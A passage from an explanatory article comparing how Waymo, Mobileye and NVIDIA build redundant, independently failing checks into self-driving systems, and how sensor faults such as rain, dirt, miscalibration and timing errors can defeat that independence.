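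Waymo answers part of this objection. It writes that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". The Critic also examines recordings of real journeys, whose outcomes are known. If the car had to brake suddenly for a cyclist it had not predicted, the recording can expose the error even if the Critic would have made the same mistake. This helps improve later versions of the Driver, but it comes too late for the recorded journey.

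Waymo's strongest evidence is its safety record. After more than 100 million driverless miles, it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. This is evidence for the whole system, including the sensors, maps and training, so it can't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented. Measuring that would require knowing how often the layer blocked a path and what would have happened if it hadn't.

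Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo, which has a head start. Mobileye has a commercial interest too, since it sells technology from its camera-only system for driver assistance. These interests are reasons to check the companies' technical arguments against measurements, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA sells driving software called DRIVE AV, which runs two systems side by side. One is an end-to-end AI system that learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions and uses Alpamayo, a model that combines vision, language and action. The other is a safety-certified system with its own perception and planning. The software's uses range from driver assistance, including in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, to driverless operation.

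The two systems probably work in very different ways, so some of their errors should differ. But safety certification does not establish that they fail independently. A certified system could still misread a scene for the same reason as the learned one, especially if both use the same cameras. NVIDIA's product description does not explain how the systems settle a disagreement.

The table compares the three companies according to these documents.

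| Company | What is separate | What is shared | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Sensors, world models and development fleets | The RSS safety rules | Whether the channels share teacher networks or labels |
| Waymo | A validation layer in the car | One foundation model for Driver, Simulator and Critic, which also produces validation signals | What sensors, data and models the validation layer shares with the Driver |
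| NVIDIA | Two systems for perception and planning | The DRIVE Hyperion hardware platform | Whether the systems share sensors or training data, and which one prevails when they disagree |

Mobileye gives the most specific reasons to expect different errors, because it separates the sensors as well as the software. Waymo has the most driving experience, but its account is less clear about whether the checker has its own world model. NVIDIA's description is too general to judge either way.

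### Faults that cross sensors

Channels with different sensors are still on the same car and exposed to the same weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* sorts faults into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Most of the hardware faults it lists affect only one type of sensor, such as dead pixels in a camera or a lidar's laser losing power. The faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike are mostly in the other categories.

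| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rain, snow or ice | Scatters light and weakens radar signals |
| Mud, dirt or insects on the sensor covers | Creates blind areas or weakens the signal |
| Water inside the housing | Can cause a short circuit and total failure |
| Wrong record of a sensor's position or angle | Puts objects in the wrong place |
| Wrong time stamps | Combines observations from different moments |
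| Crash in the communication software | Stops the data |

A fault that can affect every type of sensor does not always affect them all at once. Mud can cover a camera without covering the radar, but heavy rain reaches all the sensors. Mobileye's earlier argument for independence relied partly on bad weather having little effect on radar. The taxonomy also describes radar as resilient to poor visibility, but says that water and dirt on its cover weaken the signal. Radar is therefore a useful but not fully independent check in bad weather.

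Calibration errors can either create disagreement or hide it. If one sensor slowly turns by a degree, it will place an object 50 metres ahead about 87 cm to one side. Its readings will then conflict with those of the other sensors, which may cause false alarms but reveals the problem. If a workshop aligns all the sensors to a reference that is itself a degree off, every world model will have the same error, so comparing them won't reveal it. The taxonomy calls gradual drift "particularly insidious" because the car keeps driving while the sensors slowly become less consistent.

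Faults can also combine. A misaligned sensor is harder to detect in fog because it weakens the data that would expose the misalignment. Two channels that each tolerate either fog or misalignment alone may not tolerate both at once, and tests that introduce one fault at a time would not reveal this.

The researchers who created the taxonomy have released software that adds such faults to recorded data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. A developer could use it to simulate rain or a timing error in every channel at once, then count how often all the world models miss the same object. This would produce many more joint failures than ordinary driving does, and so help to measure the dependence that BMW's engineers find hard to estimate. To turn the counts into a failure rate, the developer would also need to know how often each condition occurs on the road.
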